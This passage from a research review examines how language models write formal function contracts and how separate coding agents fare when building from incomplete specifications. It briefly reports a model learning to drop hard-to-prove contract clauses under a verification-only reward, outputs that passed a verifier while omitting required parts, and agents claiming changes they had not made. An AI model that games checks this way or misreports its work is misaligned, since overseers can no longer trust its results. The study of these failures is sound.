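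| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

Across the three models, 185 specifications accepted a wrong program. The researchers classed 111 as misled, meaning that they followed the faulty code, and the other 74 as too weak. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of the 185, and 27 of those were misled.

A failed proof is weak evidence that a specification is good. Each of the three models gave only about a quarter of the wrong programs a specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. GPT-5.5's true share may be higher, because 303 of its specifications were too complex to classify or gave inconclusive results. The models could probably do better with their reasoning mode on, which the researchers had switched off.

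Letting the models revise their work helped less when the code was wrong. A failed proof is a reason to change the specification or its hints if the code is right, but it may be a reason to leave the specification alone if the code is wrong, and the model isn't told which is the case. For wrong programs, the share of GPT-5.5's specifications that were faithful peaked after one round of revision and then fell.

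Yet GPT-5.5 could often detect incorrect programs. With HoarePrompt, a method in which the model traces a program's behavior in ordinary prose, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs in a smaller sample and only 6.4% of the incorrect ones. So in many cases it could detect that a program didn't meet the requirement but couldn't write that requirement in a form a verifier could use.

### Catching real bugs from comments

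A function's comments can describe what it should do even when its code does something else. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) tested this on 525 past bugs in large Java projects, taken from the Defects4J collection. They had GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, write postconditions from the comments on each faulty function, with or without its code. A postcondition caught a bug if it accepted the repaired function in all tests and rejected the faulty one in at least one. The models' postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12.2%, which Lahiri cites as "one in eight real bugs".

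One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, but the code sometimes produced longer lines. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed the maximum, which exposed the bug.

The one-in-eight figure pools 40 postconditions per function, ten from each combination of two models and two prompts. With ten attempts per function, GPT-4's best single set-up caught 47 bugs, or 9%. Somebody would also have to pick out the useful postconditions, because at best 39% of GPT-4's individual attempts ran and accepted the repaired code. A postcondition that misses a bug isn't necessarily wrong, though, because the prompt asked for only one aspect of each function's behavior. The postconditions also described only normal results, so they missed most of the bugs in which a function wrongly raised an error or failed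 to raise one.

GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when given the faulty code and 35 without it. Endres and colleagues suggest that this is because the comments often left things out. Faulty code can therefore mislead a model about one detail while supplying many others that are correct. Relying on a faulty program's behavior alone works badly. Daikon, an older tool, infers postconditions from a program's behavior as it runs. In a test on 101 bugs that other methods had caught, it found only one correct postcondition that exposed a bug.

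### Functions that do not exist yet

A decomposer usually has no code to read for the function it is specifying. Zhang and Zhai tested the closest case by removing the code of every function in the file and leaving only the comments, signatures and overall structure. GPT-5's share of complete answers fell from 29.8% with both comments and code to 17.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 23.7% to 15.0%. Claude's postconditions still accepted correct behavior 59% of the time, down from 65%, so removing the code mainly made them weaker. Claude also sometimes added its own requirements. For example, one function's comment said that it removed repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but Claude's postcondition also ruled out leading underscores.

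Wang and colleagues also hid the code and gave the models only the problem statement and the function's signature. GPT-5.5's success rate on correct programs dropped to 10.4%, but this exaggerates the difficulty for a decomposer, because nobody can write a loop invariant for a loop they haven't seen. On the 48 programs with no loops or branches, GPT-5.5 verified 60% without the code and 65% with it. On the 59 programs with branches but no loops, it verified 37% without the code and 59% with it.

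In one respect, a decomposer has an easier job than these models had. It decides what the new function is for, so it doesn't need to infer the purpose from somebody else's comment, and there is no old bug to copy. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that starts from a function's intended use even for existing code. It specifies callers first and derives each function's contract from what its callers expect, combining their expectations if there are several.

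In other respects, the decomposer's job is harder. The callers may not exist yet either, so what they need from the function is part of the same unfinished plan. The comments in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, which average about 45 words, describe functions that somebody had already built and tested. A decomposer has to foresee the special cases that the comment writers could record after running into them.

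## Do contracts that work for single functions also work together?

The figures so far come from judging each contract against its own function. In a finished program, the contracts also have to work together. A contract can be true of its function and still give the caller too little information, as in the earlier example of the largest number in a list.

### Sorting without keeping the elements

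Suppose a program has to find the median of a list, which is the middle value once the list is in order. It calls one function to sort the list and another to pick out the middle element:

```
sort(a) -> b
    postcondition  b[i] <= b[j] whenever i < j

middle(b) -> x
    precondition   b is sorted and has an odd number of elements
    postcondition  x is the element halfway along b

median(a) = middle(sort(a))
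    precondition   a has an odd number of elements
    postcondition  x is the median of a
```

The first contract requires only that the result be in order. Every correct sorting function satisfies it, returning 1, 1, 1, 5, 9 when given 9, 1, 1, 5, 1, and the median is 1. But an implementer who decides that repeats are unwanted might return 1, 5, 9, which also satisfies the contract, and the program would then give 5 as the median. The contract also permits an empty list, which has no median.

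To prove `median` correct, a verifier needs two implications:

```
Pre_median(a) and Post_sort(a, b)                        imply  Pre_middle(b)
Pre_median(a) and Post_sort(a, b) and Post_middle(b, x)  imply  Post_median(a, x)
```

Both fail because the sorting contract doesn't guarantee that b has odd length or that its elements are related to those of a. Adding one clause, that every number must occur in b exactly as often as in a, fixes both. Without that clause, the verifier reports an error in `median`, even though the code of all three functions is correct and the fault is in the contract of `sort`.

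Contracts that a verifier accepts individually often fail when combined. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He et al., 2026) chained existing verified Rust functions wherever one function's output type matched the next one's input type, keeping the original contracts and proofs. The verifier, Verus, accepted 86% of candidates with one function, 57% with two and 30% with three. The conversion caused some of these failures, since 14% of the single functions also failed. But if that had been the only problem, about 73% of the pairs and 63% of the triples should have passed. The other failures probably happened because one function's postcondition doesn't always imply the next one's precondition, even when their types match.

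### Restoring contracts in a chain

Fang and colleagues tested language models on chains that had passed verification. They deleted the functions' postconditions and proof annotations, including loop invariants, and the model had to restore enough of both for Verus to accept the whole program. The benchmark has 100 chains at each of four lengths.

One of the two-function chains takes a list of words, collects the last letter of each word, and checks whether any of those letters is a Z. For "az" and "by", the first function returns z and y, and the second returns true. A separate piece of code, the driver, calls the functions in order and asserts that each result satisfies the original postcondition of the function that produced it. Verus doesn't use the functions' bodies when it checks the driver, so it can prove these assertions only if the model gave each function a strong enough postcondition.

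The "expected" columns in the table show an independence baseline. If a model succeeds on each function independently with probability p, it should succeed on a chain of N functions with probability p^N. For GPT-5.6-Sol, that gives 0.94² = 0.88 for two functions and 0.94³ = 0.83 for three.

| Functions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Expected | Kimi-K3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | | 87.9% | |
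| 2 | 69.0% | 88% | 69.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 83% | 57.9% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 54% | 0.0% | 28% |

A third model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, managed 12% of the single functions and none of the longer chains.

GPT-5.6-Sol did far worse than the baseline. Its 35% success rate on three functions is what the formula predicts for a model that succeeds on only 70% of individual functions, so functions that it could nearly always handle alone became much harder in a chain. Kimi-K3's shortfalls of 8 and 10 points could be chance, given so few chains. Its scores on two and three functions both fit a success rate of about 83% per function. Even at that rate, it should have solved about 16 of the ten-function chains, but it solved none.

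The shortfall shows that joining the functions causes additional failures, at least for GPT-5.6-Sol, but not that bad contracts are to blame. Among the runs in which GPT-5.6-Sol failed verification, 55% of those with two functions and 70% of those with three had errors both in the driver and elsewhere in the program. So most failures involved more than a missed link between otherwise finished pieces.

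### What the chains leave out

The test requires little reasoning about what each function should guarantee. The driver needs the original postconditions for its assertions, so they stay in the file as definitions with names such as `step1` and `step2`. A model can copy `step1` into the first function's contract without working out what it should contain. In the median program, for example, the model could copy the clause about keeping the elements.

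That leaves the proofs as the harder part, and they depend heavily on the tools around the model. Fang and colleagues used an existing agent called AutoVerus, which first asks the model for loop invariants, then feeds back errors for up to ten rounds of repair. The limit was the same for one function as for ten, and GPT-5.6-Sol's failed verification runs had used all ten rounds. Each repair reply was also limited to 4,096 tokens, which may be too few to print a ten-function program in full. The set-up may therefore partly explain the zero scores on ten-function programs.

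*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models and agents on proof tasks from real Rust systems. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 17% of the tasks with a simple agent, 20% with AutoVerus and 41% with an agent designed for the benchmark. Changing the model made a larger difference, with success rates from 17% to 94% under the same simple agent.

On 19 of the ten-function chains, GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program that Verus accepted but that lacked required parts of the original file. A system that checked only whether Verus accepts a program would have counted all 19 as successes. Fang and colleagues' final check rejected them because it restores the original definitions and driver and rejects any answer that has dropped them. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) guards against the same problem in Dafny by rejecting any draft that is missing an original contract clause.

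A similar shortfall appears in another part of CodeWalk that involves no proofs. Fang and colleagues took bugs from the same file of a real project and had a model repair several at once. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 bugs when given one at a time, so it would be expected to repair every group if combining bugs added no difficulty. It fully repaired 86.5% of the pairs and 78.6% of the groups of three. One edit can disturb another in a shared file, and the model had to work out from the failing tests how many bugs there were. Implementers working on separate pieces would not disturb each other's edits in this way, but they would depend on the contracts between their pieces.

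### Writing the contracts from nothing

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DafnyComp, a harder test of contract writing. The benchmark's original version has 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions from LeetCode problems, where each function's output is the next one's input. The researchers removed the contracts, leaving no copy of the intended postconditions in the file, and the model had to write new contracts that let the whole program verify.

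Thirteen models from 2025 or earlier almost always failed. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 3.7% of the programs with one attempt and 7% with eight. Nine of the others scored below 1% even with eight attempts. (The paper also gives an average of 3.69%, but the eight-attempt scores it lists average about 1.3%.) In a revised version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs whose functions call one another in more varied patterns, and reported a best score of 2% on the chains with eight attempts.

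Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures from the original version, sorting them automatically and checking a tenth by hand. In 39%, one function's contract did not guarantee what another function needed. For example, `digitSum` correctly adds up the digits of a number, but a model left out the postcondition that the result is at least 0. The next function requires a non-negative input, so the verifier rejects the program. In another 22%, the contracts or proof hints contradicted the code or each other; one answer asserted that 0 is at least 1. In 14%, the model failed to carry a longer argument through, for instance by writing a loop invariant that stops being true after a few passes. The remaining 25% were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. The largest group involves the same kind of gap as the median program, but most of the failures could also have occurred in a single function.

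### Is it the chain or the task?

Xu and colleagues contrast these scores with success rates above 58% on single-function benchmarks, and conclude that current model architectures cannot reason across functions. But the comparison varies the task as well as the number of functions. In DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, the contracts are supplied and models add only proof hints, whereas in DafnyComp models must write the contracts themselves.

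*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, suggests that the change of task matters a good deal. It had models write contracts for chains, in a related benchmark also named DafnyComp, and for simpler programs that mostly need one or two functions. GPT-4o hardly ever succeeded on either set, though it did well on DafnyBench. Yan and colleagues suspect that it had seen DafnyBench programs during training.

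The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark is also evidence against a fixed limit. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains from Python to Dafny and wrote the original contracts. It worked through each program in fragments, with up to ten rounds of corrections when the verifier rejected its work. It completed 564 of 1,200 chains (47%), and the benchmark programs come from those. When the same model later had to restore the contracts without feedback, it succeeded on about 3% with eight attempts. It had more freedom the first time because it was also writing the Dafny code, but it could evidently produce contracts that work together.

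Training helps too. Yan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny programs, after which it scored 8.3% on their chains with one attempt. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 14.0%. Claude, which had written the training examples, scored 2.7%, and the other models without this training scored close to zero.

When the reward depended only on passing verification, the model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. The researchers therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract, which meant proving two implications:

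```
Pre_reference                     implies  Pre_model
Pre_reference and Post_model      imply    Post_reference
```

A new contract passes the comparison if it permits every input that the reference permits and guarantees at least as much about the result. With the full set of rewards, 14.0% of the chains verified, but only 7.7% both verified and passed this comparison, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. A chain can verify with weak contracts if no function in it needs the missing clauses, so even DafnyComp's low scores may overstate how often the contracts were good.

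### Stronger contracts and newer models

Huang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in April 2026 on 232 programs from Yan and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | Verified, one attempt | Verified, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| SpecRL (7 billion parameters) | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.0% | 15.1% |

The 232 programs may be easier than the full set, because they are the ones for which the researchers could build a set of wrong results to test contracts against. Even so, the three general models in the table verified 7% to 11% at the first attempt, whereas earlier ones had mostly scored close to zero. Three other general models stayed below 5%. The contracts were still weak, with GPT-5.1's first attempts ruling out only 19.6% of the wrong results on average.

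The most direct evidence that weak contracts make chains fail comes from training SpecRL, Huang and colleagues' own small model. They trained two copies of the same model, rewarding both for code that compiles and verifies. One copy was also rewarded for matching a reference contract's strength, as in Re:Form. The other, SpecRL, was rewarded more for each additional wrong result its contract ruled out. SpecRL verified 10.4% of the chains at the first attempt, compared with about 7.8% for the other copy, even though a stronger contract is harder to prove for its own function. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger contracts let the callers verify. As that explanation would predict, the difference was much smaller (26.4% to 24.8%) on a set of longer DafnyBench programs, most of which have only one function.

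These models had no chance to read the verifier's errors and try again. Breen and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on DafnyBench, where the contracts are given. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68.5% of the benchmark in a single attempt and 92.7% when their system returned the errors to it for up to 20 rounds, with most of the gain in the first five. Feedback may help less when the model also writes the contracts, because the model can satisfy the verifier by weakening them.

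CodeWalk and DafnyComp also chain together unrelated functions, so there is no larger purpose from which to work out what each one should guarantee. A decomposer, by contrast, knows why `median` sorts its list, and can check what the next step needs before it writes the contract for `sort`. ConVer refines contracts from the caller downwards in this way, and reportedly has a high success rate.

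## What happens when separate agents build from an incomplete specification?

If the decomposer skips that check, the implementers will still return code, but each will have guessed whatever the contracts left out. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) removed detail from specifications step by step, had separate agents build from what was left, and measured how much worse the results became.

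### Two agents, half a class each

The experiment used 51 Python classes. A class is a group of functions, called methods, that share stored data. A method called the constructor sets up that data. One of the classes keeps student records, with six methods for tasks such as adding a student, recording a score and calculating an average. Each class came with tests and was scored by the share that passed.

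Each class had four versions of its specification. The first had detailed comments with usage examples. The second had the same comments without the examples. The third had short comments that didn't name any data structures, so "add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions". The fourth had only the signatures.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, built every version in two ways. In one, a single agent saw the constructor and wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents wrote alternate methods without seeing the constructor or each other's code, and a program joined the results. To provoke disagreements, the prompts told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries. (A list keeps items in order, while a dictionary finds each item by a key, such as a student's name.)

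| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full comments and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full comments | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short comments | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The pair trailed the single agent by about 30 to 35 points at every level of specification detail. Chacón Sartori concludes that better specifications don't remove the disadvantage of working separately. They do reduce it in relative terms, since the pair reached 66% of the single agent's score with the fullest specification and 44% with signatures alone.

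The pair lost 15 points when the examples were removed, but only 6.5 when the names of the data structures were removed, though Chacón Sartori also stresses the importance of those names. In a repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the pair lost 24 points without the examples and 5 without the names. Examples may work better because they show the exact layout of the data. In the student class, one example prints the stored data, a dictionary of students in which each student has a dictionary of courses and scores. The word "dictionary" alone would not specify most of that layout.

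### A list on one side, a dictionary on the other

The student class shows how the pieces clash. Working from signatures alone, one agent stored the scores in a list and the other in a dictionary:

```
agent A   self.scores = []
          to find an average, search the list for the student's scores

agent B   self.scores = {}
          to record a score, self.scores[(student, course)] = score
```

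The two halves passed none of the 31 tests when combined. Agent B's method crashes if agent A's constructor has created a list, because a list can't store an item under a student and a course. A single agent with the full specification passed 30 tests.

The class would have failed some tests even if both agents had used dictionaries. The specified signature for adding a student has a name, a grade and a major, but agent A's version takes an identification number and a name. Agent B's method for finding students with a failing score returns a dictionary, but the full comments require a list of names.

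It is also unclear how often agents would disagree if nobody told them to, because the experiment did not include a pair without the opposing instructions. Chacón Sartori argues that these instructions stand in for the different prompts and habits that agents have in practice. This is reasonable for agents from different teams, but a decomposer would probably give every implementer the same model and the same general instructions, so both agents might well choose a dictionary.

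Experiments with games suggest that separate models may not always make the same choice. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), models had to cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand. With more reasoning, the smaller models Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini more often invented a convention and assumed that their partner would follow it. But stronger models gained from more reasoning. In one game, Claude Opus 5's rate of revealing information rose from 0% to 74%.

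### Hidden code and separate decisions

The two agents in the main experiment were at a disadvantage both because they couldn't see the constructor and because they worked separately. Chacón Sartori tried to distinguish these effects on 50 classes by testing the single agent and the pair with and without the constructor. The scores are averages over the four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
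|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by about 11 points and the pair's by about 15. Splitting the work lowered the score by about 16 points with the constructor visible and 20 with it hidden. Chacón Sartori therefore calls the lack of joint decisions the larger cause.

The single agent's loss probably comes from tests that depend on details of the original constructor, which an agent that invents its own will fail. It can't come from a disagreement, because all the agent's methods use the structure it picked. A decomposer can avoid this loss by writing the shared code before any agent starts, much as Parnas required for decisions that affect several modules.

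The 16 points are harder to interpret. Both agents had the same constructor and instructions to leave it unchanged, so they no longer had to choose a data structure. Chacón Sartori takes the remaining loss as evidence that the opposing preferences did not cause the gap. But the prompts still contained those preferences. An agent told to use lists and also to keep a constructor that creates a dictionary had contradictory instructions, which alone could produce faulty code. The pair also ran at a higher randomness setting than the single agent. The figure therefore probably overstates what two ordinary agents would lose.

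### Repairing the class afterwards

Another experiment tested whether a third agent could fix mismatched halves. On 53 classes, two agents with opposite preferences worked from signatures alone, and the third agent then combined their code. In some runs, the third agent also received the full specification, a report of the conflicts between the halves, or both.

| Merging agent's specification | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
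|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full comments and examples | 88.9% | 82.3% |

A single agent that wrote the class from the start scored 88.3%, and the merging agent did as well when it had the full specification. Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from a failed split.

That conclusion goes too far, because the merging agent sees the whole class and may rewrite any of it. It scored close to a single agent both with the full specification and with signatures alone, where a single agent had scored 55.8% in the main experiment. The two halves therefore seem to have contributed little. The result shows that one agent can write a class from a good specification, even when it is also given two bad drafts. The better test of separate building is the pair's score of 58.2% when both agents had the full specification themselves. Requiring a merging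 agent to read and rewrite everything also gives up the main advantage of splitting, which is that no agent has to handle the whole program at once.

The conflict reports didn't help because they identified a mismatch but not which side was right. If one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, only the specification can show which one the tests require. For the student class, a merging agent working from signatures alone passed 14 tests without the report and 2 with it.

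The program that wrote the reports compares the two halves without running them. In the main experiment with signatures alone, 43 of the 51 classes scored below 50%. The program flagged 30 classes, including 29 of those 43, and missed the other 14. Because so many classes scored below 50%, even random flags would have been right most of the time.

In the repair experiment, joining the two halves without a merging agent scored 0.0% over all 53 classes, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.6% that pairs with the same kind of specification scored in the main experiment. The 0.0% figure makes the damage before repair look worse than it did in the main experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison between merging agents.

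### Agents that can talk

Agents that can message each other could in principle settle whatever a specification leaves open. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same code, each requiring about 50 changed lines. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, so they knew the features were compatible, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code.

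Each agent received one feature to add and its own copy of the project. It could message its partner at any time, and the message appeared in the partner's next prompt. When both had finished, the benchmark merged their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
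|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Letting the agents message each other made no significant difference to their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages, and Claude pairs on 25.9% with them and 27.3% without, even though Claude used a fifth of its steps for communication. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, they raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%, but this advantage disappeared when the benchmark used more forgiving merge methods.

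The agents often agreed on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, both had to extend a function that groups items, such as users by city, in the template library Jinja2. One agent added an option called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other added an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent put both options in its function signature, but it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default when it should have been off, and neither agent corrected the mistake. A shared contract with the clause "`case_sensitive` defaults to False" would have settled the default before either agent started.

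On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would succeed about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that mismatches also accumulate. But 46 tasks from three groups are a small sample, and these tasks were evidently much easier than the rest.

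In a later version of the paper, published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues compare the agents with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three out of ten for agents, so people can divide such work successfully. Part of the difference is coding skill, since even a single GPT-5 agent solved fewer than half of the tasks. But the best models still failed about half the time when each agent could build its own feature alone, which a lack of coding skill can't easily explain.

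### Which failures would a better specification prevent?

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by main symptom. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. The remedies in the last column follow from the paper's examples, but the researchers did not propose them.

| Symptom | Share of failures | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents built the same thing | 33.2% | Give each function to one agent |
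| Incompatible designs | 29.7% | Fix the shared design in advance |
| Repetitive messages | 14.7% | Unclear |
| Unanswered questions | 8.7% | Answer the question in the specification |
| Claims the partner couldn't check | 4.3% | Check the code |
| Broken promises | 3.7% | Check the code |
| Other | 5.6% | Mixed |

A better division of work would help with the largest group more than better contracts would. In one case, an agent was adding a text pattern for identifiers in curly braces and warned its partner not to add the same pattern. The partner added it anyway, without the braces, and the merged program kept the wrong version. A decomposer that assigns each function to a single implementer would normally prevent this.

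Many of the incompatible designs also look preventable, though a contract for a single function would not prevent all of them. In one case, one agent added functions to a file while the other rewrote a class in the same file. The changes merged without warning, but the new functions were lost. A contract that listed those functions would have exposed the loss when somebody tested the merged file. Preventing it would also have required a plan that kept the two agents out of each other's code.

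Together, these two groups make up about 63% of the failures, which is a rough upper limit on what a better plan could have prevented. More detail would not have helped with broken promises, because the agents already had an agreement. For example, one agent announced that it would add two settings to a constructor and later reported that it had, but the merged code contained only one. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. They attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had told them, 32% to commitments that agents failed to keep, and 26% to poor communication. Implementers that ignore a message might also ignore a specification.

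CooperBench had no decomposer to set boundaries between the two jobs, and its features overlap by design. Its low scores therefore measure how well agents coordinate without a plan, not how well they would do with a carefully planned split.

### Newer models without opposing instructions

The same gap appears with models from 2026. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParallACT, a benchmark in which two agents work on the same project for different people. Nothing in the prompts pushes the agents towards incompatible designs, but the researchers chose tasks that require coordination.

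In the "complementary" tasks, the two pieces must share an interface, so they won't work together if, for example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes a caller that expects a dictionary. In the "contradictory" tasks, both agents must change the same code, and simply combining their changes doesn't work. Complementary tasks are closer to fine-grained decomposition, which normally gives each function a single implementer.

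The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 35 complementary and 50 contradictory tasks. Costs are based on token use and scaled so that a single agent's cost is 1.

| Set-up | Complementary | Cost | Contradictory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates both to subagents | 77% | 1.18 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Second agent continues from the first one's code | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
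| Two agents that know both requirements and can talk | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |
| Two agents that can talk | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |

Six combinations of open models and coding tools showed the same pattern. Their average success rate fell from 72% with one agent to 53% with two unaware agents on complementary tasks, and from 60% to 19% on contradictory ones.

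Mediratta and colleagues examined every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 with one agent or with two working in parallel. In 53% of the complementary failures, the two pieces merged cleanly but differed on a name, a signature or the shape of the data, which are details a contract is supposed to specify. Single agents failed for other reasons, mostly because their code didn't do what the tests required.

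In one complementary task, two agents extended a security tool that identifies network devices. The first had to make the tool recognise a type of switch and output its hardware name, and the second had to read that name and choose the matching software names. The second agent didn't know about the first, so it wrote its own code to produce the hardware name, and the two versions clashed. When the agents knew about each other, the combined code worked. A decomposer could have prevented the clash by specifying which piece produces the name and in what form.

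Telling each agent the other's requirement and letting them talk nearly closed the gap on complementary tasks (83% against 86%). A message channel alone did much less, with the best of four versions reaching 77% on complementary tasks and 32% on contradictory ones. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. An implementer may therefore have already built on a wrong guess by the time it reads a message. A specification avoids this problem because the implementer has it from the start.

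Not all of the success with shared requirements came from separate work, because in 15% of those conversations one agent built both parts and the other withdrew.

The delegating agent is the closest to a decomposer, since it sees both requirements and divides the work without writing any code. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved three fewer complementary tasks and two fewer contradictory ones than an agent that did everything itself. The open models scored about 13 to 14 percentage points lower on average when they delegated. A strong model that knows the whole job can apparently delegate two pieces with little loss, though the samples are so small that the true loss could be larger.

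Better tests for the individual pieces did not solve the problem. On contradictory tasks, the combined program passed only 38% of the time even when each of the two unaware agents could run the hidden tests for its own requirement. A single agent with the tests for both requirements passed 98% of the time.

### Contracts that a program enforces

The tasks in CooperBench and ParallACT involve two changes to existing code. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build whole Python libraries from written descriptions. A leader first divided each library into modules and listed the functions each module would offer the others. Three workers then built the modules in parallel. In one set-up, the workers coordinated through ordinary messages. Another set-up used the same plan and division of work, but the workers had to record their agreements as contracts, which the program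 running the agents enforced.

These contracts contain names, signatures and the structure of results. The program uses them to create placeholder functions, so a worker can write a caller before the real function exists. When a worker submits a module, the program compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If a contract changes, workers who depend on it cannot finish until they read the new version.

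With Claude Opus 4.8, a single agent passed 71% of the tests on one benchmark and 65% on another. Teams that used ordinary messages passed 52% and 51%, while teams with enforced contracts passed 70% and 68%. Across five models and three benchmarks, single agents averaged 47%, teams with messages about 41%, and teams with contracts 52%.

This is good evidence that coordination failures are avoidable, although contracts may not explain all of the improvement. The system also passed useful discoveries between workers, and Xue and colleagues did not measure how much each part contributed to the scores. They estimated that teams communicating by message used 22% of all their tokens to redo work because of incompatible decisions. With contracts, the program caught at least one violation in 54% of the tasks in one set of runs, so workers often broke written agreements.

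The check covers the code's form, not its behavior. It could catch a function that returns a list where the contract promises a dictionary, but it would miss the search function's mismatch between -1 and the list's length, because both are whole numbers.

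## Can models specify design decisions as well as behaviour?

A contract can specify exactly what a function returns and still leave most design decisions open. Suppose a social network needs a function that returns everyone who follows a given account. It is easy to write a postcondition requiring the result to contain each follower once and nobody else. But that postcondition doesn't specify where the program stores the follower data, which module may change it, how long the function may take for an account with 100 million followers, or what happens if a machine fails halfway through an update.

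Contracts rarely express these design decisions because a contract relates inputs to results, and very different programs can satisfy the same contract. A designer can add some decisions as extra clauses, such as a limit on running time. Other decisions concern several calls. For example, whether the computers in a cluster share their work evenly depends on all the calls together, and the rule that a bank must not move money twice when it retries an interrupted transfer applies to two runs of a function.

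Tests can also miss differences in design. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from recovered design documents. Agents given the architecture as well as the requirements divided the program more like the original, but agents without the architecture passed just as many tests. The tests needed a fixed interface, which had already settled part of the design, so the result doesn't show that design has no effect on correctness.

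A model that receives only a list of features may do little design. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes three trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 built every feature but put the data in one shared store with no boundaries around it. The average quality score was 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the prompt also described the architecture. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which included compliance with rules that the features-only prompt had left out.

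As Parnas insisted, a decomposer has to settle any decision that several pieces share, such as where to store the followers, before anyone starts building. Otherwise the pieces may clash, like the list and the dictionary in the student class. But the best choice may depend on something the decomposer can learn only from later work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives the example of a code-search tool that first handles only Python and later has to handle five more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program must rewrite much of it later, but there is no reason in the first requirements to avoid that design.

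### Where to store the followers

Red Planet Labs, which makes Rama, a platform for building the server side of applications, ran into this problem while trying to get Claude models to build whole systems without human help. *Teaching LLMs to one-shot complex backends at scale, report #1* (2026) describes giving the model the required operations and limits such as maximum response times. Hidden tests then check the program's results, its speed, how evenly it spreads the work and whether it survives failures, so a bad design can fail even if every result is right.

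One task was to store a social network's followers on a cluster that divides its data into partitions. Report #3 in the series (August 2026) compares several designs. Keeping all of an account's followers in one partition overloads that partition whenever a celebrity posts. Spreading every account's followers over all the partitions balances the work, but the program must search every partition even for an account with ten followers. The models kept choosing this design, or one that used a single partition for small accounts and all the partitions for large ones. The better design adds partitions as an account gains followers, for example one for every 1,000.

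The cost shows up in "seeks", the disk lookups that begin each read. For an account with 5,000 followers, the designs need the following numbers of seeks:

| Storage design | 1 partition | 16 partitions | 128 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one partition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread over all partitions | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| One partition up to 1,000 followers, then all | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| One partition per 1,000 followers | 1 | 5 | 5 |

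A seek takes about half a millisecond, so 128 seeks take 64 milliseconds of disk time and five take 2.5. All four designs return the same followers and satisfy the same postcondition.

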